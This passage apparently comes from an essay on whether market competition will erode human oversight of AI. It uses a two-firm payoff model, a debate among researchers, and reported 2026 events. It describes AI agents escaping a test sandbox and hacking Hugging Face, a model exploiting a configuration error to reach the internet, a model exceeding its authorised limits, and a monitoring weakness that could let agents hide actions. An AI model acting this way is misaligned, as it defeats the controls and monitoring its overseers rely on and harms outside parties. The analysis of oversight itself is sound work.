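Suppose that each firm that cuts review also does $4 million of harm a year to people outside the industry. If the law makes the firm pay for all of that harm, x rises from 3 to 7, which is more than 5. If its rival keeps review, a firm now earns $5 million by cutting and $7 million by keeping review. If its rival cuts, it earns nothing by cutting and $2 million by keeping review. Both firms therefore keep review. They do so only if they have to pay for more than half of the harm. If victims recover only 40 percent, x rises by 1.6 to 4.6, and both firms still cut.

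Liability also works badly for rare disasters. The $4 million could be a 1 in 250 chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm. A firm with only $100 million can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is $400,000 a year, and it cuts review.

Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer can pay the full billion. The insurer would charge a careless firm about $4 million a year more than a careful one, which is enough to make both keep review. But the insurer must be able to tell the two apart. If it accepts a signature as proof of review, it will charge both the same, and being careful won't lower either firm's premium. To check, the insurer could plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as a regulator could.

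The choice also changes if customers find out whose errors did the damage. The careless firm then bears the whole $6 million of lost trust, which is more than the $5 million it gains by cutting review. But the margin is narrow. If cutting review won a firm $4 million of business instead of $2 million, its gain (c + g) would be $7 million, and both firms would cut review even though customers knew whom to blame. It would help more if customers could see the review itself before anything went wrong, because some would leave a firm that cut it.

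The firms could also agree to keep review. A firm that broke the agreement would gain $2 million in the first year, then lose $3 million in every later year once its rival noticed and cut review too. Keeping the agreement is therefore better for firms that expect to compete for a long time and can see what the other is doing, but a firm that expects the race to end within a year would gain more by breaking it. An AI laboratory may see itself in that position if it thinks the first company to automate its research will pull permanently ahead.

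### The case that companies will stay in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies have their own reasons to control AI, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They expect market forces to keep people in charge for the most part, and regulation to do so where market forces don't. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and overseeing it.

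They accept the competition argument when a person must approve every action. They write that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful one. They expect cheaper kinds of control to survive, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, automatic shut-offs, and actions that people can reverse. In the two-firm example, the firm would keep one of these controls if it prevented the same errors, cost half a million dollars, and delayed the firm so little that its rival gained only half a million, since c + g would be 1 and x would still be 3.

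Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

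Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping a company compete is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did best, while Cruise took more risks and was about to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety was part of the reason. But this is a small sample, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, was still competing. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the case best supports them as an example of regulation punishing carelessness. The market rewarded Waymo's careful engineering, but its cars have no driver, so the example doesn't show that competition keeps humans in the loop.

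Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to cut safety. They list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early airlines, which could all leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that such races end when inspections, liability or labelling make companies bear that cost themselves. They name social media as an industry where this hasn't happened. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Harm from these algorithms is harder to trace to a company than harm from a car crash, and researchers still disagree about how much there is.

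Both sides therefore agree that companies cut corners when others bear the consequences. They disagree about whether companies will face the consequences of careless AI use soon enough to keep human oversight in place.

### Is there enough time?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replies that advanced AI will spread quickly and disputes that control is enough if the AI's goals are wrong. The group says it disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI will start improving itself in a repeating cycle, which the group expects within two to ten years. Car makers and regulators had about a century to develop safety standards. If the forecast is right, AI regulators will have far less time, and firms that think the race is nearly over will have less reason to keep agreements.

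Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers already use AI heavily to build AI, and that its role is more likely to grow gradually than to take off at one moment. They also argue that putting a better model to use in a hospital or a bank takes longer than developing it, because organisations have to change. But AI laboratories are organisations too, and they have quickly handed much of their own coding and research to AI. A careless rival could gain most from skipping review in this work, where the company developing the AI also uses it.

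Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Hendrycks about what a good record proves. They expect an AI system to be given consequential work after it has done well at less critical tasks, and they see this as protection. Hendrycks describes the same process, in which people remove oversight after a long run without errors, but sees it as the danger. Each view is partly right, because a good record rules out common errors but not rare disasters.

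Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can work to weaken the rules that would make them pay. They expect requirements for human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the reason to get around it. Europe's delayed duties and California's narrower firing law are consistent with that, though a legislature can also have good reasons to delay or narrow a law. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the strict rules that high-risk industries already follow whether or not they use AI. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they propose ways to make society more resilient to AI's harms without restricting which models companies may release. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, which is a problem for an argument that relies on governments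 to fill the gaps.

Researchers also disagree about rivalry between countries. Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that countries that hold AI back will fall behind those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, argue that accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen, so a government gains little by tolerating them. They compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, noting that fear of nuclear power accidents led to a backlash in many countries. The comparison works for hospital software, but less well for an AI agent that can break into computers anywhere.

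### The laboratories in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, the new policy doesn't commit it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the competition argument predicts. A laboratory far ahead of its rivals would lose little by stopping for a month, but one level with them could lose its customers and its influence over how the technology develops. But the pledge was about what Anthropic would do in a future emergency, so the change doesn't show that its staff did any less checking afterward.

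From July, several laboratories disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

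These incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any customer was involved. It also harmed another company. As in the two-firm example, a laboratory has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless somebody makes it pay for the damage.

Both laboratories then accepted delays. In August OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Anthropic also paused some training, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*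 reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, the Wall Street Journal reported.

OpenAI stopped twice and held back a product while its rivals were free to carry on, so a simple version of the competition argument, in which competition prevents any laboratory from stopping, is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor can say they expect companies to behave this way when badly controlled AI harms the business. A defender of the competition argument can reply that the incidents changed the payoffs. Everybody knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company faced the whole loss of trust itself, along with the threat of lawsuits and new laws. In the example, that is enough to make both firms careful.

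The pauses were also short. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues', points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but eleven days is barely an interruption.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that laboratories should coordinate how fast they advance, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would want this, because each would rather both be careful than neither. But a leading laboratory could also support a joint slowdown because it would keep its lead, and agreeing in public is easy. Both companies have also promised to admit independent evaluators, which may matter more than these statements. If the evaluators can report what they see, each laboratory could find out whether the other had reduced its checks.

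### A pause after an incident and a check on an ordinary day

A pause shows that a laboratory will accept a delay to fix a failure it knows about. Routine checking is meant to find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. If nobody notices that an agent has done something harmful, the laboratory won't pause, so a laboratory that checked less could have fewer incidents to react to.

Routine checking also delays work more over time than occasional pauses do. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 percent of a year, and each stopped only part of its work. Human review that slowed research by 10 percent would delay it by the equivalent of more than 36 days every year, including years in which nothing went wrong. Managers are most tempted to drop the review in those years, when they can see the delay but not what the review prevents. After an incident, the press, politicians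 and staff are watching, and a company that carried on as usual would lose trust.

OpenAI's changes during the September pause also don't show that it is willing to let human reviewers slow its work down every day. The company barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. These may well be better defences than having more people read commands, and they are the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

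OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because its own tests found the problem before the public could use the model, and it gave up a release by acting on the result. But OpenAI made that decision during the most closely watched months in its history. The evidence would be much stronger if a lab withheld a model for the same reason after a quiet year, with a competitor about to release its own.

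Outside checks can also find what a company has missed. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and reported several weaknesses in October, according to The Straits Times. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

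Laboratories could show that they routinely put effort into oversight by publishing how much of their agents' work people review each month, how long the reviewers spend on it, and how many planted errors they catch. If competition is weakening human review, those figures should fall in quiet months and when a rival is about to release a new model.
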